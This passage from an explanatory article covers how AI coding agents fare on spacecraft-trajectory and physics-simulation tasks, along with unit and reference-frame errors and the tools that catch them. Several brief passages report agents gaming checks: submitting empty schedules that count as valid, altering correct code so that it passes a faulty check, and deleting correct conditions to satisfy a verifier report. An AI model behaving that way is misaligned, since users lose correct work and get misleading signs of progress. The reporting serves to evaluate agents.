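Del Campo and colleagues also graded the plans separately from the code. Experts at the University of Auckland who had taken part in GTOC 12 wrote 26 true-or-false criteria, such as whether a plan collects the mined material as late as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the plans, with 100 intended for each model. These are the average results for six of the nine models:

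| Model | Objective (4 criteria) | Choosing asteroids (5) | Low-thrust estimates (4) | Mission structure (8) | Coordinating the fleet (5) | Total out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 22.2% | 88.0% | 29.1% | 36.8% | 9.30 |
| o1 | 7.0% | 13.4% | 56.8% | 19.3% | 14.0% | 5.46 |
| GPT-5 | 28.8% | 66.0% | 87.3% | 53.8% | 26.0% | 13.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 51.6% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 33.8% | 17.19 |
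| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 39.3% | 91.1% | 64.2% | 19.8% | 13.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 88.4% | 58.5% | 21.15 |

The argument that implementation caused the failures depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model whose programs the researchers debugged. Its plans met about two-thirds of the criteria, but none of its programs worked. Errors such as confusing kilometres with metres, or crashing the validator with an empty line, would make a program fail even if its strategy were good.

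But some of the implementation failures may have started in the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only about half of the criteria for narrowing down the asteroids. It scored 36% on the criterion that required an algorithm for building feasible sequences of visits. If a plan doesn't include a way to avoid most of the 3.6 billion pairs, the program is likely to run out of time.

The grades also measure what a plan mentions, not whether it would work. OpenAI's o1 often presented its plan as disconnected, numbered comments in code, and the judge gave such plans zero. But the printed prompt also gave models some of what the judge looked for. It asked for a method that needs little computation and a more accurate one for each part of the problem, and suggested Lambert's problem as part of the first. Several of the low-thrust criteria give credit for this, which may be why even GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% on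 them.

Newer models may also have had the advantage of training on the competition teams' published methods. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, only months after the competition. Teams had published their methods by the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. This may explain part of the rise from 9.30 to 21.15.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was reasonably consistent. When it graded 20 GPT-5 plans five times each, the intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single grading and 0.937 for the average of five, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded ten plans from each of the four. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own plans an average of 16.00, and the other judges gave them 16.17, so there was no sign that it favoured its own work.

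The judges agreed less well with each other. GPT-5's ten plans averaged 10.75 when GPT-5 graded them and 19.75 when Gemini 3 Pro did. Del Campo and colleagues say the models' relative standing remained stable, but the two Gemini judges ranked o3's plans first and the two OpenAI judges ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's first. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. The 12-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to dismiss, although neither model was in this comparison. The researchers had planned to compare the grades with human experts' scores but didn't get those in time.

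A better test of the claim would be to give the agent an expert's plan to implement, or have an expert implement the agent's plan. The harness could load a human-written strategy, but the study reports no results from this. The evidence does show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could describe much of a sensible mission but couldn't write a program that produced a valid one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much better plans, and might have done better or failed in the same ways.

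### Newer agents on smaller problems

A thirteenth edition of the competition came out in October 2025, according to ESA's *GTOC 13*. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested a newer agent on it or on any other complete GTOC problem. Later studies cover smaller or different problems in mission design, and their results are much better.

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to del Campo's study in method. Both studies let agents write their own code and check their work with a program that recalculated the physics. In *AstroAgentBench*, agents had two hours to solve problems such as scheduling satellite observations or designing a constellation. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each produced valid plans in all 35 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34, Claude Opus 4.6 in 26 and MiniMax M2.7 in 23. These problems involve satellites around Earth, not journeys between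 asteroids, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 could solve GTOC 12.

They do show a newer agent repairing the kind of error that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to fix. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own model of satellite orbits, and the checker reported that a camera was pointing 30.041 degrees from vertical when the limit was 30. The agent worked out that its orbital model didn't match the checker's, switched to a more suitable one and corrected the conversion between reference frames, instead of adjusting the schedule until the angle fell. The resulting plan was valid.

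Agents didn't always use the checker. Claude Opus 4.6 called it an average of 13.6 times per case on the problems that included this repair, and scored 76.50 out of 100. On a set of problems about covering regions of the Earth, it never called the checker and scored 21.22. The two sets of problems also differed in other ways, so use of the checker may not explain the whole gap.

Across all the agents, 9.1% of runs ended with a valid plan that scored zero, sometimes because the agent had submitted an empty schedule. Wang and colleagues found that in successful runs, the agent often kept a valid plan in reserve while trying to improve it. Del Campo's prompt also told the agent to store its best submission and keep refining, but the agent never produced a valid one.

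Huang (2026), in *HELIOS*, tested agents on low-thrust trajectories, including journeys between asteroids. The language model derives the equations and writes part of a C++ program, while a fixed template supplies the numerical solver and converts everything to common units. If the program doesn't compile, the model has up to three rounds to repair it. Huang tried this on 11 problems:

| Model | Compiled before repair | Compiled after repair | Converged to a solution |
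|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Compiler errors come with a message showing what is wrong, and the models fixed most of them within three rounds. Finding a trajectory was much harder. Qwen3.7-Max did best, and its code converged on 6 of the 11 problems. Some failures may not be the model's fault, because the solver starts from random guesses and can miss a solution even when the equations are right.

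One of Huang's successes resembles a small part of GTOC 12. A ship travels from one asteroid to four others in turn, staying for 30 days at each of the first three. DeepSeek V4 Flash's program found a trajectory that ended 73 metres from its target, well within the 1,000 km that GTOC 12 allows. Huang had chosen the asteroids and their order in advance, so the program didn't have to search through 60,000 of them.

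The system in *PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026), which plans how to bring one spacecraft close to another, relies even more on fixed software. Claude Sonnet 5 turned written requests into mathematical constraints, and an existing solver used them to find trajectories. It returned one for each of the 50 requests, and 47 met every requirement. In one of the three failures, the agent started with a correct constraint, ran into an obstacle and kept adding complexity until the constraint was wrong. Brosius and colleagues think a better choice of one parameter would probably have worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when it adjusted a parameter, the launch date, to fix what was actually a unit error.

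Agents also do well when they start from a program that already works. *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had models repeatedly revise a program and search the web for useful methods, scoring each revision. The best run beat the previous record on Rosetta, a trajectory problem. But in a separate experiment, giving GPT-5.6 Luna relevant documents at every step reduced its progress on Rosetta by 23.3%. It is therefore worth testing whether a warning or reference document in the prompt helps before relying on it.

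GTOC 12 also requires the agent to choose a good route through a huge number of possible stops. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and three other models on two classic problems of this general kind, finding the shortest tour of many cities and ordering jobs in a factory. The agents were good at improving strong existing algorithms but had difficulty building an advanced one from scratch. On GTOC 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to build everything from scratch. Del Campo and colleagues plan to try the easier version, in which an agent tries to improve a winning team's trajectories.

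## Finding unit and reference-frame errors

Unit errors usually start where two pieces of code exchange a number. Most programming languages store a distance as a bare number, and its unit exists only in a comment, a manual or the programmer's memory. The unit errors in the asteroid-mining programs often arose this way.

Reference-frame errors start the same way. Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) point out in *PhysFrame* that the position (1, 2, 3) means nothing without a reference frame, which is an origin and a set of axes. A robot's camera measures positions relative to its own lens, while the steering software needs them relative to the robot's body. Even a simple commercial robot can have 81 frames, and the programmer has to convert between them correctly.

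### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The Mars Climate Orbiter disappeared on 23 September 1999 as it entered orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to one file. On the way to Mars, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing slightly changed its path. Software on the ground wrote the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

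The file also had obvious formatting errors, which the team spent four months fixing. The navigators started using the corrected files in April 1999 and could see within a week that the modelled effects were too small, but they didn't find out why. Most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and their Doppler measurements could only detect motion along that line. Estimates based on Doppler data alone kept placing the spacecraft closer to Mars than other estimates did, but nobody resolved the disagreement. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. A calculation after the loss put the altitude at 57 km, below the minimum of 80 km the spacecraft needed to survive.

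The spacecraft's software did the same calculation as the ground software, but in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators could have found the error by comparing the two sets of results, but they didn't know the spacecraft was sending its own until long after launch. The investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Engineers discovered the mismatch six days after the loss.

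An agent can use the same kind of comparison. If two values that should agree differ by a constant factor, that factor may be a familiar conversion factor, such as 1,000, 4.45 (pounds of force to newtons), 57.3 (radians to degrees) or 86,400 (days to seconds). A calculation can make the factor harder to recognize, as the square root did in the falling-object example.

### A distance of one kilometre from the Sun

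The Lambert failure that del Campo and colleagues describe can be worked out by hand. Suppose the agent writes this code for a 200-day flight from Earth to an asteroid:

```python
mu = 1.327e11                      # Sun's gravitational parameter, km³/s²
tof = 200 * 86400                  # time of flight, s
r1 = earth_position(t0)            # this library returns AU
r2 = asteroid_position(t0 + tof)   # so does this one
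v1, v2 = lambert(r1, r2, tof, mu)  # the solver expects km
```

The library returns Earth's position in AU, with a length of about 1, but the solver treats this as 1 km instead of 1.496 × 10⁸ km. The solver therefore looks for an orbit that starts one kilometre from the centre of the Sun and takes 200 days to reach another point a few kilometres away.

The solver treats the Sun as a point, so such an orbit exists mathematically. A circular orbit at that distance would take only 17 microseconds. To spend 200 days on the journey without going all the way round the Sun, the ship has to leave at almost exactly escape speed, fly out about 200 million km and fall back. The speed at distance `r` on an elliptical orbit is:

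```
v = sqrt(mu · (2/r - 1/a))
```

Here `a` is half the length of the ellipse, which is about 10⁸ km for this orbit. The `1/a` term is negligible compared with `2/r`, which leaves:

```
v ≈ sqrt(2 · mu / r) = sqrt(2 · 1.327e11 / 1) ≈ 515,000 km/s
```

This is 1.7 times the speed of light. Some solvers will return it, but others, whose starting guesses and iteration limits were chosen for ordinary journeys, will stop and report that they found no solution.

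Trying more launch dates, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, can't help, because the distance is wrong by a factor of 150 million on every date. Earth's distance from the Sun varies between 0.983 and 1.017 AU over the year, so the solver receives a distance between 0.983 and 1.017 km, and the speed stays between about 511,000 and 520,000 km/s. Halving or doubling the flight time changes the speed by less than one metre per second.

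One line before the call to the solver exposes the mistake:

```python
print(norm(r1), (2 * mu / norm(r1)) ** 0.5)
```

It prints about 1 and 515,000. The second number is the escape speed at the starting point, which the agent can calculate even if the solver returns nothing. Either number is enough to show the error, because a point one kilometre from the Sun's centre is deep inside the Sun and no ship can travel faster than light. With the position in kilometres, the line prints about 149,600,000 and 42.1. The two speeds differ by a factor of about 12,230. The square of that factor is 1.496 × 10⁸, the number of kilometres in an AU, so the size of the error shows that the conversion from AU to kilometres is missing.

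A different unit error would produce different symptoms. Suppose the positions are correct but the agent passes the flight time as 200, in days, to a solver that expects seconds. If the asteroid is 1.5 AU from the Sun and a quarter of the way round from Earth's starting point, the ship must cover 270 million km in 200 seconds. The solver will probably find this trajectory easily, because at 1.35 million km/s it is almost a straight line. Printing the position would not reveal the error, so the agent would need to print the departure speed or the flight time.

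Reference-frame errors are harder to see. Astronomers use both ecliptic axes, which follow the plane of Earth's orbit, and equatorial axes, which follow Earth's equator. The two sets share one axis and are tilted 23.4 degrees from each other. If Earth's position and velocity are in equatorial axes and the asteroid's are in ecliptic axes, every distance from the Sun is still correct, and the solver returns believable speeds. But Earth's position is wrong by up to 61 million km and its velocity by up to 12 km/s, depending on the time of year.

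The asteroid-mining rules allow a ship to leave Earth at no more than 6 km/s relative to the planet, so this error could make a good journey look impossible. It would also make a search over launch dates look productive, because the error changes the results by different amounts through the year. Printing the three components of Earth's position vector will reveal the error, but printing only the vector's length won't. Earth's third coordinate stays close to zero in ecliptic axes but reaches about 60 million km in equatorial axes.

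### What the checking tools catch

Printing values depends on somebody recognising a bad one. Software can also check units automatically, and the methods differ in what they can detect.

The simplest method is dimension checking. Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, represent each dimension as a list of exponents, so that speed has an exponent of 1 for length and -1 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents. Two quantities can be added or compared only if all their exponents match. Haynes (2026), in *Decidable By Construction*, gives the example of subtracting mass times acceleration from a force, which is valid. If the programmer uses velocity instead of acceleration, the exponents don't match and the code fails the check.

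Full unit tracking attaches the unit itself to each value. Habera and Zilian list several libraries that do this, including Pint and Astropy.units for Python. When a program adds metres to kilometres, a library can either convert one of them or reject the addition. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, makes adding metres to feet an error until the programmer writes the conversion.

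In a compiled language, these checks can happen before the program runs. CORSIKA 8, which simulates the showers of particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, gives each dimension its own C++ data type, so code that adds a length to a time won't compile (Alameddine, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026, *CORSIKA 8*). When a programmer writes a height as `1.450_km`, the software immediately converts it to the base unit for length. Points and vectors also carry their coordinate system. If a calculation involves two systems, the software automatically transforms one of the objects into the other's system.

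Checking units at compile time gives a self-debugging agent compiler errors in place of some silent errors. In Huang's trajectory experiments, models repaired most compiler errors within three rounds, although those were not unit errors.

All of these methods require someone to write the code with units in mind. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) presents Phriky, a tool that works on existing C++ code without unit labels. Phriky is built for programs that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of shared robot software. ROS has standard data fields with known units, such as a velocity in metres per second. The researchers spent three or four days listing the units of 246 fields and function results, and Phriky follows those units through the rest of the program.

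This table shows how the methods would handle four errors. The entries follow from each method's rules, not from testing all the methods on the same programs.

| Error | Dimension checking | Full unit tracking | CORSIKA 8's types | Phriky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres used as metres | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Degrees used as radians | Missed | Caught if angles carry units | Missed | Missed |
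| Torque added to energy | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Equatorial axes mixed with ecliptic | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Dimension checking misses all four errors because each pair has the same exponents. It still helps find other mistakes, such as a missing square root in the falling-object program.

Unit errors in angles are hard to detect because an angle is a ratio of two lengths and so has no dimension. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but a program that treats 30 as radians gets -0.988, which is also within the valid range for a sine. CORSIKA 8's types have no exponent for angle, so they can't distinguish degrees from radians. Phriky treats radians as a plain number in multiplication but reports an error if the program adds them to a different unit. This check won't reveal that a field meant for radians contains degrees.

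Torque is force multiplied by the length of a lever, and energy is force multiplied by the distance moved. A newton-metre of torque and a joule of energy have the same base units, so a unit check can't detect code that adds one to the other. To prevent this error, a programmer would have to define torque and energy as separate types and forbid adding them.

The researchers ran Phriky on 213 open-source robot projects with about 934,000 lines of code, which took 108 minutes. It found inconsistencies in 11% of the projects. When the researchers checked the reports by hand, 40 of the 46 high-confidence reports were correct, compared with 64 of the 171 low-confidence ones. They could not calculate how many errors Phriky missed. One correct report identified a robot's distance calculation that added metres to metres squared, and its developers fixed the code as soon as the researchers asked about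 it.

Phriky's error messages would make good feedback for an agent. An example in *Phriky-Units* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) gives the line number and the two units that the program tried to add, which is much more specific than a failed test. But the low-confidence reports were wrong more often than right, so an agent that tried to satisfy all of them would change a lot of correct code.

Many of the false alarms came from constants. If a program multiplies a length by 0.001, Phriky can't determine whether 0.001 is a plain number or has a unit, so it treats the unit of the result as unknown. This is also why it can't detect a missing or repeated conversion between metres and kilometres. The tool never reports a multiplication by itself as an error, because any two units can be multiplied.

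PhysFrame similarly checks reference frames, by working out which frame each variable in a ROS program uses and reporting conflicts. In 180 projects it reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real. In one program, the programmer converted a camera's position to another set of axes for a calculation but did not convert the result back. PhysFrame relies on the naming and axis conventions of ROS, so it would need new rules to detect code that mixes ecliptic and equatorial axes.

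### Where the protection stops

Unit checks usually cover only one program. Even if both programs that exchanged the Mars Climate Orbiter file had used unit types, each could have passed its own checks, because the file contained only numbers. In *From Code to Figure*, Uehlein, Held and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in their simulations of solids under laser light by storing each dataset's unit in the output file, though the program that reads the file then has to use that information.

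Numerical solvers are another boundary. Many of them accept only plain arrays of numbers, so the programmer has to remove the units before calling one. In Astropy, there is a safe and an unsafe way to do this:

```python
r = 1.0 * u.au
r.value            # 1.0
r.to_value(u.km)   # about 149,597,871
```

The second line recreates the Lambert error in a program that tracked its units correctly until then. The third line is safer because the programmer has to choose a unit. An agent that uses a unit library should always remove units this way, and can also put the unit in the variable's name, as in `r1_km`.

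Habera and Zilian addressed a similar gap in finite element software. The language for writing the equations has no units, so their system goes through each expression and inserts reference quantities with units. It can't do this for time derivatives because the language has no built-in notation for them, so the user has to add the time scale by hand.

Developers may also turn the checks off. Uehlein and colleagues use the C++ library Boost.Units, which rejects expressions with inconsistent units during compilation, but they disable it in the production version. Every quantity then becomes an ordinary number, which makes the program faster and avoids problems with outside libraries. This is safe if someone has already compiled the same code with the checks on. An agent that edits the code and compiles only the production version would get no warning of unit errors.

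Even with the checks on, a program can attach the wrong number to the right unit. Uehlein and colleagues take input in ordinary units but calculate in atomic units, which keep the numbers for solid materials in a convenient range. One of their tests sets a temperature of 300 kelvin like this:

```cpp
Temperature T = 300./kelvin_per_au*u_temperature;
```

If an agent left out `/kelvin_per_au`, the result would still have the type `Temperature` and the code would compile. But one atomic unit of temperature is about 316,000 kelvin, so the simulation would start at about 95 million kelvin.

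Conversion factors can be wrong. Allen mentions a weather model in which an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. Allen's system can detect a wrong factor if it contradicts others. Suppose a program defines a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 metres and, by mistake, a yard as 0.9 metres. The first two definitions make a yard 0.9144 metres, so the system rejects the set. If the program contained only the mistaken definition, the system would miss the error because no other definition would contradict it.

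Some fields leave units out on purpose. Particle physicists often set the speed of light to 1 so they can write energy, momentum and mass in the same units and add their squares. A strict unit checker would reject these standard equations. Alameddine and colleagues solved this by adding a separate energy dimension for particle physics, with functions to convert to and from ordinary units.

Allen also describes a mathematical result that suggests a test for programs without unit types. If a program uses units consistently and never converts between them, the physical quantity it computes can't depend on the choice of length unit. An agent can therefore change the unit of length throughout the program and check that the answer is the same when converted back to the original units.

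If the agent rewrites the Lambert program in metres, `mu` becomes 1.327 × 10²⁰, and a correct program's conversion from AU changes from 1.496 × 10⁸ to 1.496 × 10¹¹. The correct program still gives an escape speed of 42.1 km/s. The faulty program has no conversion to change, so its escape speed rises from 515,000 km/s to 16 million km/s, and it fails the test. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it won't detect a mislabelled input, such as a file that contains kilometres when its documentation specifies metres.

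### What studies have measured

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but much less accurate when the quantities were close. Comparisons between metric and imperial units also tended to be harder than comparisons within one system.

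The researchers then tested whether the models' preferences were better explained by converting both quantities to a common scale or by combining two rough cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the two cues explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, and the true ratio of the lengths explained 69%. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the cues explained 76% and the ratio explained 2%, partly because the ratio hardly varies among such close pairs. Changing the model's internal representation of either cue also shifted its answers more than changing its representation of the alternatives did, which further supports the cue explanation.

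Checking a conversion while debugging means deciding whether two quantities in different units are equal, and these models were least reliable when the quantities were nearly equal. Calculating the conversion in code is therefore safer for an agent than judging it by reading. The models were small by late-2026 standards and had to name the larger quantity without first working through the conversion, so the result may not apply to a frontier model that can do so.

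*BioDimBench* tested methods for checking answers rather than the models that produce them. It contains 500 biomedical problems, such as calculating a dose or a dilution, with 3,000 candidate solutions. A checker that compared only the final number detected 60% of the wrong solutions, while one that compared both the number and the unit detected all of them. The benchmark's errors came from templates and the correct unit was supplied for every problem, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The 60% result is more useful because many people would test a scientific program by comparing only numbers.

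Making a model write its own unit checks can backfire. Toh, Puduppully and Chen (2023), in *VerityMath*, trained three models with 7 billion parameters to solve school-level word problems by writing short programs. In one version, the programs also recorded the unit of every quantity and stopped with an error if the units didn't match. This lowered accuracy for all three models:

| Model | Programs without unit checks | Programs with unit checks |
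|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Code Llama | 63.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 | 55.4% | 46.2% |

The unit checks were often wrong themselves. For Mistral, a faulty check stopped an otherwise correct program in 2.3% of the problems with one unit and 8.0% of those with several, or about 4.7% of all problems. Deleting the checks from the finished programs would have raised Mistral's score to about 72.9%, above that of the version trained without units. Writing down the units may therefore have helped the model, even though enforcing them lowered its score. The two versions aren't directly comparable, though, because the one trained with units also had about a third fewer training examples.

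These models are now old, and a current model would probably write better checks. Toh and colleagues also did not let the models repair a program after a failed check. In a self-debugging loop, the agent could correct a bad check, or it could change correct code to pass it. A user can reduce this risk by supplying a tested unit library instead of letting the agent write its own.

None of these studies measures how often agents repair unit errors. Del Campo and colleagues don't count unit errors separately, and Arimbur grouped failures by the kind of Python error, so a unit error that made a test fail would be grouped with any other wrong answer. In *AstroAgentBench*, a newer agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repaired a reference-frame error in its satellite model, but this is a single case. To measure the rate, researchers could insert known unit errors into working programs and compare how often agents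 repair them when given no feedback, a failed test or a unit checker's message.

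## Finding logical errors in a program that runs

A program can use the right units and reference frames and still solve the wrong problem. It might leave out a force, use the wrong material's properties, or print an average when the user wanted a maximum. Software can detect many unit errors by applying general rules, such as not adding metres to seconds. No such rule distinguishes the right equation from a wrong one, so a checker needs to know what problem the user wanted to solve.

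### A heated rod that stays cold

A metal rod 0.1 m long has insulated sides and a thermal conductivity of 50 W/(m K). Its left end is held at 300 K, and heat enters the right end at 10,000 W/m². Once the temperatures settle, all of that heat flows along the rod and leaves at the left end. This requires a temperature gradient of 10,000 / 50 = 200 K per metre, so the right end is 20 K hotter than the left, at 320 K.

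A finite element program divides the rod into pieces and solves one equation for each unknown temperature. With two pieces of 0.05 m, the unknowns are the temperatures at the middle and the right end:

```python
import numpy as np
k, dx, q = 50.0, 0.05, 10_000.0   # conductivity, length of a piece, heat entering
K = k / dx * np.array([[2.0, -1.0], [-1.0, 1.0]])
f = np.array([k / dx * 300.0, q])
print(np.linalg.solve(K, f))
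```

It prints 310 and 320. If the programmer forgets the heat and puts 0 where `f` has `q`, it prints 300 and 300.

The second run produces no error message because the equations still have exactly one solution and the solver finds it. In the finite element method, the heat that crosses an end of the rod appears as a separate boundary term. Many finite element codes set this term to zero if the program specifies no condition at that end, which makes the end perfectly insulated. The faulty program has therefore correctly solved the problem of a rod with one end at 300 K and the other insulated.

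An energy balance shows the mistake. The heat leaving at the left is the conductivity times the temperature gradient there. In the correct solution this is 50 × (310 − 300) / 0.05 = 10,000 watts per square metre, which matches the heat entering. In the faulty solution it is zero, but a rod that takes in 10,000 watts per square metre and loses none would heat up instead of staying at a constant temperature.

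The figures in this check have to come from the problem statement. If the agent takes the incoming heat from the faulty program instead, it compares zero with zero and the check passes. The same applies to the conductivity. Suppose the program includes the heat but leaves the conductivity at a default value of 1, so the right end reaches 1,300 K. If the agent uses the program's conductivity to calculate the heat leaving, it gets 10,000, which matches the incoming heat, and the check passes. With the correct value of 50, it gets 500,000 and the check fails.

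### Comparing the encoded problem with the requested one

Song and colleagues measured how often language models make this kind of mistake in MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform. Users describe a simulation in an input file made of objects, each of which adds a known piece to the equations. One object might add heat conduction, and another might add the heat entering through a boundary. As with the rod, a boundary without an object is usually insulated.

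To show what can go wrong, the researchers made five faulty simulations of a substance diffusing through a rectangle with a round hole. In one, the hole absorbed the substance, although nothing should have crossed its edge. The others omitted a source, used the same diffusivity everywhere, solved for a steady state instead of a change over time, or started from the wrong initial distribution. All five ran to completion and produced plausible results.

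Their verifier looks for such errors without running the simulation or consulting a language model. It reads the input file and uses a table of MOOSE objects to reconstruct the problem that the file describes, including every term, coefficient, boundary condition and initial condition. It then compares each of these with a reference that an expert wrote. For the rod, the reference would contain a conduction term with a coefficient of 50, a fixed temperature of 300 on the left and a heat flux of 10,000 on the right. The faulty file lacks the flux condition, so the verifier would report a violation. If it can't determine a value or doesn't recognise an object, it marks the check as unresolved.

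The same problem can be written in many ways, so the researchers tested whether the verifier would accept harmless differences. They made 962 changes to the expert files that left the physics intact, such as renaming variables or splitting one term into two. The verifier accepted all of them, while a direct comparison of objects and parameters flagged 742. Of another 1,313 changes that altered the physics, the verifier flagged 1,286 and neither flagged nor accepted the other 27.

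The main experiment used 220 simulation requests written in ordinary engineering language. An input counted as running if MOOSE finished normally, started solving before any error, or reported no error within two seconds. For the rows marked "specification first", the model wrote out the equations and conditions it planned to use before writing the input, and a fixed program then corrected some of the object and parameter names. Those rows date from November 2026, and the others date from May.

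| Model | Confirmed violation, out of the inputs that ran | All checks satisfied | Unresolved checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 of 145 (41%) | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66 of 112 (59%) | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55 of 91 (60%) | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, specification first | 75 of 132 (57%) | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, specification first | 52 of 78 (67%) | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna, specification first | 73 of 110 (66%) | 29 | 8 |
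| GPT-6 Sol, specification first | 97 of 143 (68%) | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, specification first | 40 of 133 (30%) | 75 | 18 |

The unresolved inputs may also be wrong, so GPT-6.1 Terra's true share could be as high as 44%. Running to completion was little better evidence of correctness than running at all. Of the first three models' inputs that ran to completion, 39% to 56% still had a confirmed violation.

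GPT-6 Sol got more inputs to run than GPT-5.4 did, but a larger share of them were wrong. It isn't clear why GPT-6.1 Terra did so much better. These figures don't measure how often a current agent would produce the wrong physics, because each model wrote its input in one attempt and the OpenAI models ran with reasoning turned off. An agent that can reason, run the simulation and look at the result may do much better.

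Wrong coefficients and boundary conditions were the most common errors. Of the 180 faulty inputs in the first three rows, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a wrong term in the equations and 24 a wrong initial condition, and many had more than one error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often got boundary conditions wrong, while the other two models made more mistakes with coefficients.

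The researchers also solved the inputs for 98 of the requests to see whether the violations mattered. Of the 63 faulty inputs they could compare with the reference solution, 56 gave results that differed from it by more than 1%. The typical error was about twice as large as the solution. Of the 48 inputs that passed every check, only 6 gave results that differed by more than 1%.

Two of those six had the same equations as the reference but gave completely different answers, because a thin layer in the simulation needed a much finer mesh than either the model or the expert had used. The verifier can't detect this kind of problem because it doesn't check the mesh, the coordinate system or whether the solver converged. It can also reject a correct input that uses different units from the reference.

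Errors in the expert references are another weak point. Song and colleagues had to correct 38 reaction terms in 34 of the references, and if any mistakes remain, the verifier will count correct inputs as wrong.

### Repairing code against a mistaken specification

Someone who asks an agent for a simulation usually has no expert version to compare it with. Song and colleagues therefore also had the verifier compare each input with the specification the model had extracted from the request. The model then had one repair round, in which it received either the verifier's report or a simple instruction to check its own work.

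The researchers scored the repaired inputs against the expert reference, from 0 to 1, by the weighted share of checks they satisfied. This table shows how much higher or lower the score was with the verifier's report than with the self-check:

| Model | Report based on the model's specification | Report based on the expert's specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.035 |
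| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.024 | +0.025 |

Three of the four models did worse with a report based on their own specification than with the self-check. In the rod example, suppose a model misreads the request and writes in its specification that the right end is insulated, but its input file correctly includes the heat flux. The verifier will report the flux as an extra boundary condition, and the model may delete it. In 35 cases, GPT-5.4 mini's input scored lower after a repair based on the report. In 28 of those, the model had removed a reported disagreement with its specification but introduced new errors.

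A user who only checked whether the code ran would have mistaken some of these bad repairs for progress. After repair with the report, 143 of GPT-5.4's inputs ran, compared with 138 after the self-check, even though the average score was lower with the report. Giving the five OpenAI models in the experiment MOOSE's log instead of the report changed their scores only slightly, by between −0.019 and +0.017.

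When the researchers corrected the specifications in three steps, the report's advantage over the self-check grew with each step. A user should therefore check the agent's list of equations, coefficients and conditions before asking it to repair code against that list. Mistakes in the list are also much easier to find there than in the code.

### Choices that depend on each other

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, on writing scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program that simulates the movement of atoms in very short time steps. Each model wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks.

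| Task | Scripts that ran (of 80) | Correct as written |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an aluminium crystal at 300 K and normal pressure for 500 picoseconds | 67 | 58 |
| Heat a nickel crystal from 300 K to 2,500 K at 10 K per picosecond | 57 | 23 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s | 13 | 1 |

The scripts that ran include some that only did so after the researchers replaced the forces between atoms with a dummy setting.

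The aluminium task mostly requires separate choices, such as the temperature, pressure and duration, and the models usually got these right. Their most common mistake was choosing the wrong format for the file that describes the forces between atoms.

The nickel task had the same problem with the forces, and it also required the step size and number of steps to match the heating rate. Heating the crystal by 2,200 K at 10 K per picosecond takes 220 picoseconds, which is 220,000 steps of one femtosecond (a thousandth of a picosecond) or 110,000 steps of two. A script with 220,000 steps of two femtoseconds uses values that are each reasonable, but it heats the crystal at half the requested rate. Wrong heating rates were a frequent error.

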